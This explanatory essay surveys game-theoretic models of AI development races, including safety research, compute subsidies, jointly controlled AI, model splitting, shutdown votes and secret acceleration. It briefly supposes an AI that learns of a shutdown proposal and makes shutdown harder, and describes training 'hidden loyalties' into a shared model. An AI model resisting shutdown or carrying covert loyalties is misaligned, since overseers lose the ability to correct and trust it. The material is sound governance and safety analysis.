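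| What the research achieves | Pushes towards | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge advances faster | Restraint | Keeping to a safe pace gives up less growth |
| Disaster becomes less likely at a given speed | Racing | Racing costs less |
| The winner can actually use what it wins | Racing | Coming first is worth more |
| Safety costs less speed | Restraint | Skipping precautions gains less time |
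| All parties learn how large the danger is | Either | A large danger deters racing and a small one invites it |

Most advances in alignment research combine several of these effects. For example, a reliable test for hidden goals in an AI system would show everyone how common such goals are, help developers remove them, and let the winner of a race trust its own system.

### Faster safety progress and a smaller hazard

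The first two effects are easy to confuse, since both make AI safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they have opposite results. Take the earlier example, with α = 2 and β = 1 per decade, a safety threshold that rises at speed g and a constant hazard above it, but raise the discount rate to 5 per decade, or 50% a year. For two firms that start level, exactly at the threshold, this table shows what each course is worth in years of current profit:

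| | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: g = 0.5, hazard 0.8 | 2.22 | 2.08 | Racing or pacing |
| Faster safety progress: g = 0.9, hazard 0.8 | 2.44 | 2.08 | Pacing, but not racing by everyone at all times |
| Smaller hazard: g = 0.5, hazard 0.3 | 2.22 | 2.33 | Only racing |
| Both changes: g = 0.9, hazard 0.3 | 2.44 | 2.33 | Pacing, but not racing by everyone at all times |

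Faster safety progress makes pacing more valuable, because the firms can then grow at nine-tenths of full speed without any risk. A smaller hazard makes racing more valuable and leaves the value of pacing unchanged. With the hazard at 0.3, the firms race forever, and the chance of disaster reaches 50% after about 23 years. They accept this risk because racing gives them about 5% more expected profit than pacing.

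If the firms would have raced anyway, the cut in the hazard still helps, lowering the chance of disaster over the first decade from 55% to 26%. But if the firms were more than about 53% likely to pace before the cut, it raises the overall risk for that decade, and the increase is larger the more likely they were to pace.

The discount rate is high because the proof that racing is the only outcome requires the discount rate and the hazard to total more than 5. With a hazard of 0.3, more patient firms still couldn't sustain permanent pacing, but the theorem doesn't rule out more complicated arrangements between them.

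If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, a higher g makes racing less dangerous, because capability pulls ahead of safety more slowly. That weakens a firm's reason to pace, but a higher g also reduces the growth the firm gives up by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect matters more, so faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain. But it may not be enough to stop firms from racing. At the discount rate used here, their formulas imply that universal racing remains an equilibrium for every g below 1 if each year of full-speed progress beyond the threshold adds 8 percentage points or less to the annual hazard. If it adds 4 points or less, permanent pacing is never an equilibrium.

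### How a safer technology can make a race more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a similar reversal in a race between states. In their model, each state learns about a new technology in three steps, and the technology is perfectly safe at the third. Before then, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second step, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing reduces a state's utility by its enmity, e.

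In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster at each attempt, and one state is a step ahead of the other. If the most powerful version carries a 25% risk, both states wait, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. By the model's formulas, the race then ends in disaster about 4% of the time. If research cuts the risk of the most powerful version to 15%, both states deploy it at once, and the chance of disaster rises to about 16%. Even if research made the most powerful version almost as safe as the weaker one, the chance of disaster would be about 5%.

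Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*. They suggest autonomous weapons as a real example. Major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. After a partial improvement in safety, governments could decide that such weapons are safe enough to field, even though large risks remain.

Safety research is more likely to help when enmity between states is high, because hostile states may already be deploying their most powerful technology, in which case they have no restraint left for safer technology to weaken. Between states on better terms, a safety advance has to be larger before it does more good than harm. Lower enmity never increases the overall risk in the model, so this is not a reason to favor hostility. Stafford and colleagues also assume that states find the least dangerous equilibrium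 available. If real states often fail to, they have less restraint to lose, and safety research looks more beneficial than it does in the model.

A small change to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model shows the same effect in a race between developers. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the highest that gives the runner-up no reason to undercut it, and the chance of disaster is 20%. Suppose research then removes part of the danger at every level of precaution:

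| Share of the danger removed | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 20% |
| A quarter | 0.47 | 40% |
| Half | 0.4 | 30% |
| Three-quarters | 0.4 | 15% |

Skipping precautions now adds less danger, so the runner-up is more willing to skip them and the leader has to cut its own. The leader never needs to cut its precautions below 0.4, because at that level the runner-up couldn't win even with none. Once the leader reaches that level, further research only makes the race safer. In this example, research has to remove more than two-thirds of the danger before the race is safer than it was at the start.

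Gan finds a milder effect among three laboratories that are already racing. In his model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later stage. He varies how much knowledge each month of that research produces:

| Productivity of safety research | Computing power put into capability research | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if that share had stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
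| 0.75 times the baseline | 95% | 89% | 86% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 66% | 63% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 59% | 51% |
| Twice | 95% | 44% | 32% |

More productive safety research always lowers the risk here, but the laboratories respond by racing faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. They also race at the maximum speed when safety research is unproductive, because researchers would learn too little during a delay to justify waiting. When research is very productive, the laboratories again have little reason to wait, because little danger remains for further research to remove.

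The models give different results on whether added risk-taking outweighs the safety gain because they start from different situations. Gan's laboratories race from the start and adjust their speed gradually. The other two models that allow restraint can start with Fudenberg and Koh's firms pacing or Stafford and colleagues' states waiting, and a modest safety improvement can end that restraint all at once. A safety gain does net harm when it is large enough to make parties drop their precautions but too small to make their new behaviour as safe as the old. It helps if the parties were already taking the greatest risks available to them, or if it removes nearly all of the danger.

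### Making safety cost less speed

Research can also make precautions quicker or cheaper. In the example with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, a one-fifth cut in how much precautions slow development is enough to make the leader take every precaution, which lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to zero. The runner-up would now have to skip more precautions to gain the same speed, and the extra danger makes this not worth doing. If research instead removed a fifth of the danger, the chance of disaster would rise to 36%.

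When safety costs less, developers are more careful, but they don't necessarily slow down. Safety also has to be cheap relative to capability. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied whether a government or chip supplier could make a race safer by lowering the price of computing power. In their model, each developer splits the computing power it buys between safety and performance, which helps it win. A better-performing system may also be harder to make safe, and they call this added difficulty a *safety tax*.

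When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes the outcome safer only if the gains in safety outweigh the risk added by better performance. Let a and b be the exponents with which safety and performance grow as more computing power is spent on each, and let t, the safety tax, be the percentage by which a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster fall when performance rises by 1%. Doubling the computing power spent on both multiplies each developer's odds by 2 to the power a − tb. If a and b are both 0.5, the odds improve by 19% when t = 0.5 and worsen by 16% when t = 1.5. Research that lowers the safety tax can therefore determine whether a later fall in the price of computing power makes the outcome safer.

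Subsidising a single developer has equally mixed results. A subsidy so large that nobody else can compete makes disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer can win easily and still spend heavily on safety. A smaller one may make matters worse. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its competitors can also backfire, since they respond by spending less on safety to keep up. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tested, a subsidy did more good when it went to the developer that feared disaster less. The subsidy gave that developer an advantage that let it spend more on safety, while its more worried rival was reluctant to spend less in response.

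Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so they have not proved that the patterns always hold. The case for a very large subsidy also assumes that developers care only about winning. If they also want powerful AI sooner for its own sake, the favoured developer will spend part of the money on speed even after its rivals give up.

A rule about how developers divide their computing power avoids part of this problem. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to put 25% of its computing power into safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. But the laboratories then shift computing power from their customers to capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%. Adding a common limit on capability research would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

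### An AI that obeys only its owner

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that successful alignment creates its own danger, because a group can use a powerful AI to dominate a rival only if the AI follows instructions. An aligned AI pursues the goals of some group, which they call its *alignment target*. If the AI is powerful enough to overpower everyone else, the group can order it to do so, and nothing in the AI's goals protects anyone outside the group. A misaligned AI might still be catastrophic, but its owner couldn't rely on it to carry out a long plan for seizing power.

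The figures from Tan's example show how this could start a race. A launch has a 50% chance of being safe, costs 10 and can win a prize of 60. Suppose even a safe AI does what its owner wants only 30% of the time and is otherwise harmless but useless. The expected prize is 0.5 × 0.3 × 60 = 9, which doesn't cover the cost, so neither player launches. If researchers make every safe AI obedient, the expected prize rises to 30. Each player would now rather launch than let its rival go first, even though a launch is just as likely to end in disaster.

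Aligning an AI to a single principal can also make both sides more afraid of losing the race, because an AI that follows the winner's every order threatens a defeated rival much more than a safe AI that nobody can turn into a weapon. Katzke and Futerman associate three dangers with a race to superintelligence, and better alignment reduces only one of them, the loss of control. A rival still has reason to attack the project, and an obedient AI makes it easier for the people in charge of it to overpower their own country's institutions.

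The argument depends on whom the AI obeys. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if an AI is aligned with everyone whose interests count morally, there is nobody outside that group for it to harm on the group's behalf. Even if it is aligned with fewer people, some kinds of alignment are less useful to a would-be dictator. An AI might keep the goals its owner had when training ended, even if the owner later changed their mind. This *static* alignment would make a long seizure of power harder to direct, though the two sets of goals could drift so far apart that the AI became misaligned. Researchers could also try to build AI systems that have limited goals, or that rely on learned habits instead of long-term plans. Such systems have less reason to seek power for themselves, so they can be safer without being more obedient.

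Partial alignment might be enough to prevent an AI takeover but not enough to let the AI's owner take over. It could also leave both dangers in place, because an AI that is too unreliable to be safe may still follow a single catastrophic order.

These replies show that alignment doesn't have to help a would-be dictator, but most current techniques would work for one. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers, so whoever selects and instructs the raters decides what the model learns to value. In constitutional AI, another model supplies the ratings. Its inventors acknowledged that it makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". A small amount of further training can also undo a model's alignment, so anyone who holds its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, can give it a new target. A promise to align an AI with all of humanity would do little to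 reassure a rival if one company or government could retrain the AI in secret.

Techniques that protect a model against misuse add less to this danger, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider them essential, along with good governance. They also favour *AI control*, which limits the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned. Control may still encourage racing by making disaster less likely, but it adds less to the value of winning than obedience does.

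### Whether a slowdown also slows alignment research

The case for pacing depends on safety research continuing while capabilities slow down. In Gan's model, if safety research produced no knowledge, a month of delay would only prolong exposure to existing danger, and even laboratories that decided together would go at full speed.

Supporters of racing argue that alignment research depends on frontier models, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. Results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, so researchers need powerful models to study. Powerful models can also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more capable systems, and Google DeepMind's safety plan also relies on help from future AI. If safety can advance only as fast as capability, slowing capability development would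 bring little benefit.

However, the danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety, and a slowdown can narrow that gap even though it slows both. Suppose the safety threshold rises at a speed of 0.25 when capabilities stand still, plus half the speed of the frontier. If firms race at speed 1, the threshold rises at 0.75, three times as fast as in a pause, but capability still pulls ahead of it. If they slow to 0.5, safety research slows by a third, but the threshold also rises at 0.5, so the firms can stay on it and avoid the danger.

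A complete pause is less effective still when safety research depends on new models. If the firms are already a year of full-speed progress above the threshold, safety research needs four years to catch up in this example, twice as long as if it advanced at a rate of 0.5 regardless of what the firms did. If safety knowledge advanced only when capabilities did, it would never catch up, and the pause would never end. The case for slow, steady progress over a pause therefore gets stronger the more alignment research depends on new models.

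The strength of this dependence is uncertain and probably differs between kinds of research. During a slowdown, researchers can keep studying existing models with computing power that would otherwise have gone into training new ones. AI assistance may also favour capability research, because agents do best on tasks with results that a program can check, and much alignment work is hard to check. If that gap in ability persists, AI would help capability researchers more than safety researchers during a race.

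Access to frontier models also does little good if a race takes away the time and resources to study them. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team working on its plan for an automated researcher, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never gave the team the 20% of computing power it had promised. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. These harms apply even if every new model is valuable to study.

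### Which research favours restraint

Whether a safety result favours restraint depends partly on who has it. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold applies to both firms, so it represents knowledge that both can use. If only the leader knew how to go faster safely, its rival would have to fall behind or go faster than it safely could, and a disaster would harm both firms. In Tan's model, a firm has a reason to launch first if it believes its own launch would be safer than its rival's. A private safety advance lets its owner believe this, and sharing the advance removes that reason to go first.

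Stafford and colleagues advise more caution about sharing small advances. They think that when rivals are holding back from a dangerous technology, it may be better to wait to share the research until it is good enough to remove most of the danger. Researchers could also work on making a less powerful version safe, so that states have an alternative to the riskier one. Sharing is more likely to reduce the risk when enmity is high and states would deploy their most powerful systems anyway. These recommendations are hard to apply because someone has to predict whether a rival would keep holding back after learning of the advance.

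A leader could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side does better by keeping it. But the leader has too little reason to offer this pact when the laggard is close behind, which is also when a developer in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes the greatest risks.

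Accurate measurements of danger can lead to racing or restraint, but they favour restraint where racing is most dangerous. Suppose the true hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model is 0.8 and one firm believes it is 0.3. The optimistic firm then forces a race, with a 55% chance of disaster in a decade. A measurement that convinces both firms of the true figure makes pacing possible. If both firms instead believe the hazard is 0.8 when it is really 0.3, an accurate measurement leads them to race, with a 26% chance of disaster in a decade. Measurements have to be credible to the more optimistic party, which will suspect a rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

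Measurements of capability have a different effect, because developers learn from them how close the race is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and drastically cut safety when they learn that they are close. Overall, the risk is lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory. In such a race, a test that shows how dangerous a system is without showing how capable it is would be especially valuable, though danger and capability are hard to separate.

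Methods that let one AI serve several principals, none of whom can redirect it alone, would do the most to counter the third effect. The AI would then be useful to the party that would otherwise have lost the race, which would lower the enmity that drives both sides to take risks.

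## How several parties could control one AI and keep to the bargain

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, propose a research goal, Objective 7.2, of making joint oversight by companies and governments so easy and appealing that developers feel much less pressure to race. They suggest, for example, designing a system to take in the beliefs and values of several users instead of one.

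It matters how easily parties can bargain over a joint AI's behaviour, because each can always go back to building its own system. Critch (2017) argues in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that parties are more likely to do so when the bargaining is difficult or complicated.

Critch and Krueger warn that joint control could turn into collusion. Two companies that run one AI together might gain too much power over their competitors and the public, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Objective 7.2 may therefore have to wait for forms of cooperation that avoid this risk. Close ties can also spread one institution's failure to the other, and a joint committee can fall into groupthink.

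### Which shares both parties would accept

Suppose again that sole control of powerful AI is worth 1, and that losing a race or suffering a disaster is worth 0. One developer is ahead and would win a race 70% of the time. Racing carries a 30% risk of disaster and sharing carries a 10% risk. A share's value is proportional to its size, which makes a deal harder than if half of control were worth nearly as much as all of it.

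Racing is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 to the leader and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the follower. Sharing gives them 0.9 to divide. To match what it would get from racing, the leader needs 0.49/0.9, or about 54% of control, and the follower needs 0.21/0.9, or about 23%. Both do better by sharing if the leader gets between about 54% and 77%. The leader would refuse an equal split because it would get only 0.45.

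Sharing produces 0.2 more than racing. If the leader and the follower split that gain evenly, the leader gets 0.59 and the follower 0.31, so the leader gets about 66% of the total.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) makes the same argument about armed conflict. War destroys things both sides value, so under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both would prefer to fighting. The puzzle is why states sometimes fail to reach one.

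Part of Fearon's answer is that each side knows more about its own strength than the other does and can gain by exaggerating it. Suppose two developers are evenly matched, but each puts its own chance of winning at 65%. Each then expects 0.455 from racing and demands about 51% of control, so no division satisfies both. Critch and Krueger suggest that a trusted third party could help rivals agree on who would probably win, and that the joint venture could then give that side slightly more influence. The third party would have to see each side's most closely guarded work, and each side would want to look stronger than it is.

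Another possible obstacle is that control of an AI may be hard to divide. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that parties can still reach a deal over an indivisible prize by drawing lots for it. In the example, a draw that gives the leader a 66% chance of sole control is worth as much to each side as the 66–34 split. But the loser has to accept the result even though it may still have the means to race.

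### Why the leader might break the deal later

A deal that benefits everyone today can still fail because one party will later gain by breaking it. Fearon and Powell call this a *commitment problem*.

Suppose the two developers agree to share, and the leader's position improves while they work on the joint system. Before the launch, it can still leave and race, with the usual 30% risk of disaster. The share it needs in order to stay depends on its chance of winning at that point:

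| Leader's later chance of winning | Smallest share it will keep to | Most the follower can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 78% | 0.20 |

The follower can get 0.21 by racing now. If the leader's chance of winning will rise to 90%, a deal that gives the leader between 70% and 77% still suits both. If the leader will be certain to win, it will break any deal that gives it less than 78%, and a 78% share leaves the follower with only 0.20. The follower therefore races at once, and the two get 0.7 between them instead of 0.9. A deal that divides the gain evenly, giving the leader 66%, would hold only until the leader's chance of winning passed 84%.

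This can happen even if both parties understand each other perfectly and the leader means to keep its word. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an attack. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

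Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within a single period exceeds the gain from agreeing. In the last row of the table, the leader's value from racing has risen from 0.49 to 0.70, an increase of 0.21, which is just more than the 0.20 gain from agreeing.

Fast progress makes large shifts in power more likely, because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. It also leaves less time to compensate the follower. In Powell's model, the parties divide benefits that arrive in each period, so a party that loses power slowly can take extra benefits as it does. If power shifts all at once, the follower depends on promises about a future in which it will be weak.

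In the example, the leader could save the deal by handing over in advance something it can't take back, worth between 0.01 and 0.21 of the value of controlling powerful AI. Even the low end of that range may be more than a company can pay before that AI exists. Computing power might be a better payment than money, because handing it over would also limit the rise in the leader's chance of winning.

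An advantage from moving first can also break a deal, even if neither side is gaining on the other. Suppose the leader wins 85% of the time if it breaks away first, but only 55% if the follower does. The leader then needs a 66% share to stay and the follower needs 35%, which adds up to 101%. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later.

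Deals are easier to reach before anyone knows who will lead. Two evenly matched rivals each expect 0.35 from racing and 0.45 from an equal split. The equal split would fail once either had more than a 64% chance of winning the race, but they could agree now that whoever pulls ahead will get a 78% share and the follower 22%. Each still expects 0.45, because each is equally likely to end up ahead. The eventual leader would have no reason to leave the deal, even if it were certain to win. A follower that already knows it is behind would refuse those terms. This is a strong reason to negotiate early, while several developers still think they could come first.

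### Passwords, split models and fixed goals

The parties could build the bargain into the system instead of relying on promises. The simplest method that Critch and Krueger mention is a program that runs only after several users have entered their passwords. A shared AI could handle routine work freely but need every party's approval for major actions, such as retraining itself or taking part in a military operation.

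Passwords are little use against a party that holds a complete copy of the model, since it can run the copy on its own computers without the lock. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, propose that no party should have a complete copy. They divide a model's weights between the parties, so that each must take part whenever anyone uses or trains it. If Alice holds the first layer of a network and Bob holds the rest, a training step works like this:

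1. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob.
2. Bob runs it through the remaining layers, measures the error and works out how to adjust his weights.
3. He sends Alice the information she needs to adjust hers.

Cryptography offers stronger protection but requires much more computation. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so the parties can keep the model encrypted and divide the key among themselves. According to figures that Martic and colleagues cite, each multiplication then takes more than 1,000 times as much computation, so an hour's work would take over a month. In *secure multiparty computation*, each party holds a share of every number, and no share reveals anything by itself. This requires more than 24 times as much computation, plus heavy communication, and the protection fails if the parties collude.

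Splitting a model between parties takes little extra computation, but one party might rebuild the part it lacks. Martic and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers and game-playing agents, erasing one layer, and measuring how much retraining it took to restore the original performance. They report the retraining as a fraction of the original training, so 1 means that rebuilding the model takes as much training as starting again. The type and position of the missing layer mattered more than the number of weights in it. Game-playing agents were harder to rebuild than image classifiers because the attacker had no record of how the trained agent had played.

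That last result is less reassuring for joint owners, who would normally have watched their system at work and could have kept records. The experiments also give only upper limits on the effort an attack requires, since a faster method might exist. They used networks that are small by today's standards, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that researchers have done relatively little work on splitting models for this purpose. Another approach is to run the model inside secure hardware that enforces the parties' agreement, which the paper describes as still hypothetical.

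Splitting an AI between parties can help even if one of them could eventually rebuild the part it lacks. Suppose a leader with a complete copy would be certain to win, but rebuilding a missing part would delay it enough to lower its chance of winning to 90%. The smallest share for which it will keep to the bargain then falls from 78% to 70%, and a deal is possible again. The party with less computing power should hold the part that is hardest to rebuild, because its partner can retrain faster.

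The parties could also fix the AI's goals in advance so that no party can change them alone. If this works, the AI keeps to the agreed division even after one party has become much stronger. But a mistake in the goals would be just as hard to change, so the parties would need a way to amend them together. All of these methods apply only to the shared system, so a party with enough computing power can still train a separate AI in secret.

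### One AI for parties with different beliefs

Fixing the goals in advance requires a rule for weighing the parties' interests. An obvious rule is to give each party a fixed weight and have the AI maximise the weighted sum of how much each party values the outcome. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this rule when the parties agree about how likely each outcome is, but *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that it is the wrong rule when they disagree.

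They look for a policy that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, when each judges by its own beliefs. An AI with such a policy has to judge how well an action serves each party using that party's own beliefs, updated by what the AI observes. It also has to multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the AI has observed since.

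Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one assigns an 80% chance to rain tomorrow while the other assigns 20%. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio is 1 to 4. The AI is in effect settling a bet between them, even if neither cares about the weather.

Critch and Russell use a cake to show why both parties would want this. Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If their robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and no robot with fixed weights can give both of them that much.

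The parties have good reason to accept such a rule at the start. In the rain example, each is confident that it will win the bet, so each expects to hold 68% of the weight on average. Differences of opinion, which often ruin negotiations, would then help the parties reach a deal.

A problem arises afterwards, because the effect of a 4 to 1 ratio depends on how the parties value larger shares. If every doubling of resources is worth the same to them, the AI divides resources 80 to 20. With the values in the cake example, the winner gets everything.

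The shifts also compound. Suppose one party gives a 55% chance to each of a thousand events, the other gives 50%, and 550 of them happen. The first party was only slightly better at forecasting, but its weight is now about 150 times the other's. A powerful AI would observe far more than a thousand events, so almost all of the weight could end up with the party that forecasts best, which might well be the one with the best AI of its own.

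Critch and Russell say that the rule could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after it settles their bets. The commitment problem arises again here, because two level rivals in the earlier example each need at least 39% of control to stay in the deal, and a loser left with 20% would rather race. The rivals could limit the bets so that each share stays between 39% and 61%. With the rain forecasts, each would then expect about 57% of control instead of 50%, and the loser would still have no reason to leave. A limited bet seems much more acceptable to a government than the full rule.

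The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have decided not to change their own. Critch points out that a party may have seen evidence that the other lacks, in which case they should trade information before they bet. A party may also gain by misreporting its beliefs or exaggerating what it could get without a deal. A Pareto-optimal bargain can still be unfair, since an AI that serves one party and ignores the other also meets the definition. The parties still have to negotiate the starting weights.

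### Removing the motive to fight over an AI's goals

Bargaining over weights assumes that each party wants the AI to serve it in particular. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal that favours nobody. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agree. Its programmers would have no more say than anyone else. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no motive to fight over how the first such AI is initially set up.

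He reaches this goal by asking what advice he would give terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to trust their present opinions and to include everyone in the world. They would give him the same advice, since neither side could persuade the other to serve it alone. If every careful team would build the same AI, none of them would care who finished first. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, enmity would be zero, so the leading team could take every precaution.

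Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether teams would still find something to fight over, leaving aside those that simply want to take over the world. They might, because the programmers have to choose how the AI extrapolates people's wishes and how it measures agreement, and these choices could lead to different futures. A rival would also need proof that the AI really had this goal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the proposal as something to do only if one is extremely confident that one can align an AI on complicated targets. Developers in a close race are unlikely to have that confidence.

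By the bargaining figures, a leader with a 70% chance of winning wants at least 54% of control. Yudkowsky's proposal counts everyone equally, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an American government in the lead would give up a great deal by accepting it. It might still agree if it believed that other people, on reflection, would want much the same things as its own citizens. The proposal therefore works best between parties who think their disagreements come mostly from ignorance and haste, and does little for those who believe their values conflict.

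### Vetoes and deadlock

If every party has a veto, each can stop the AI from harming it, but together they may keep the AI from doing much. Critch and Krueger warn that a shared system could stop being worth sharing if parties keep shutting down their parts of it. In the bargaining example, the deal fails if deadlock wastes more than 22% of the value of sharing, because that leaves the parties less to divide than the 0.7 they expect from racing.

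Shutdown is the most important decision to get right. Critch and Krueger consider both a rule that requires every overseer to agree and one that lets any of them act alone. Suppose there are five overseers. Each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month and an 80% chance of noticing a real danger, independently of the others. The choice of rule then makes a large difference:

| Votes needed for shutdown | Chance of a false shutdown in a month | Chance of stopping a real danger |
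|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| Two | 2% | 99% |
| Five | Almost zero | 33% |

Requiring two votes avoids most false alarms and still catches nearly every real danger. The advantage would be smaller in practice because real overseers would often make the same mistakes, especially if they rely on the same tests. With only two parties, the rule must require either one vote or a unanimous one, with no option in between, which is a reason to add neutral overseers.

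If a society depends on the AI, a party that has the right to shut it down and would suffer less than others from losing it can demand concessions by threatening to switch it off. Critch and Krueger would give this right only to secure and trustworthy institutions and make it revocable if it is abused. They also see the danger of such threats as an argument against building AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

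Yudkowsky's proposed AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it would have to fail visibly and safely if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. But he came to worry that requiring more agreement for action than for prevention would lock in the programmers' first attempt if the requirement also applied to changing the rules. Joint owners of an AI must likewise decide how much agreement a rule change should need. They could require unanimity for dangerous actions and let a large majority amend the procedures, though a party in the minority would then have less protection.

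### Hidden loyalties

A party can also cheat while staying in the deal, by secretly training the shared AI to favour that party. Such a *hidden loyalty* might have no visible effect until it decides the outcome of a crisis. The follower has more reason to worry about this, since the leader will probably have built most of the system. With a 34% share, the follower expects a value of 0.31 from the deal. It would do better to race if it thinks there is more than a 32% chance that the AI has a hidden loyalty to the leader.

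Splitting the model helps because neither party can retrain it alone. But a party can agree to a training step without understanding what the data will teach the AI, so each would want its own experts to examine the data and run tests that the other party hasn't seen.

Inspection conflicts with splitting the weights, though. An expert who examines all the weights for hidden loyalties could also copy them, and a party with a complete copy can break away from the agreement. A neutral inspector or secure hardware might resolve this, but both parties would have to trust the inspector or the hardware's maker. To protect against individual insiders, Critch and Krueger suggest procedures that let developers change a dangerous system without being able to read all of its code.

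The overseers also need a way to discuss their suspicions without the AI finding out. Critch and Krueger point out that a committee member who suspects the AI is misaligned may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the AI could learn of the proposal and make shutdown harder. But Critch and Krueger also want the AI to understand its committee well enough to predict when a member might break away and compete. They leave open how to reconcile this with the committee's need for privacy.

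### People outside the bargain

Two parties can agree to a bargain that benefits them both and harms everyone else. Critch and Russell's rule depends only on the beliefs and values of the AI's principals, so a policy can be Pareto-optimal for two governments and disastrous for a third. Joint control protects outsiders from some dangers. Critch and Krueger note that one group might risk public safety to further its own agenda, and that a second group has reason to object if it would suffer the harm without sharing the agenda. Outsiders lose that protection when the policy benefits both groups and harms only outsiders.

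Most outsiders lack the bargaining power to secure a place in the agreement. The smallest share a party will accept depends on what it could get by racing, and a country with no chance of winning would get nothing by racing. It would accept any share, so the others need not offer it much. The few countries that supply essential chips are the exception.

Yudkowsky would instead count every living person from the start, and would include others, such as chimpanzees, only if those people's extrapolated wishes favored it. Developers who wouldn't go that far could still set aside part of the control for everyone else. In the bargaining example, the two developers could give away up to 22% and each still do at least as well as by racing. If the leader's chance of winning could later rise to 90%, they could give away less than 7%, because the leader would need most of the gain from sharing to have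 a reason to stay. Technical limits on breaking away would therefore leave more for people outside the bargain.

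## Detecting and punishing a party that speeds up in secret

The locks on a shared AI do not stop one of its owners from training another AI elsewhere. A firm that has only agreed to keep to a safe pace can cheat even more easily, by going faster in private. In the first version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of renewed racing deters firms from speeding up because each sees at once when the other does. If discovery takes months, a firm can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

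### How much delay restraint can survive

Later in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a *detection lag*, L, the time between a firm's secret acceleration and its rival's discovery of it. A new model earns money and creates danger only once its developer deploys it, and the rival learns of the model at the same moment. Suppose two firms are pacing side by side on the safety threshold and one begins to race. Its rival keeps to the safe speed, g, for a time L, then discovers the acceleration and races too. By then the first firm is ahead by L(1 − g), and the gap never closes because both firms now move at full speed.

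L* is the lag at which secret racing pays exactly as much as pacing, and in the middle range of risk pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than that. With a discount rate r and a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the two courses have these values, as multiples of current profit:

- pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- secret racing: (1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/(k + (1 − g)β), where k = r − α + gβ + λ

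In the second formula, the first term covers the time when the rival is still pacing and the other covers the open race that follows.

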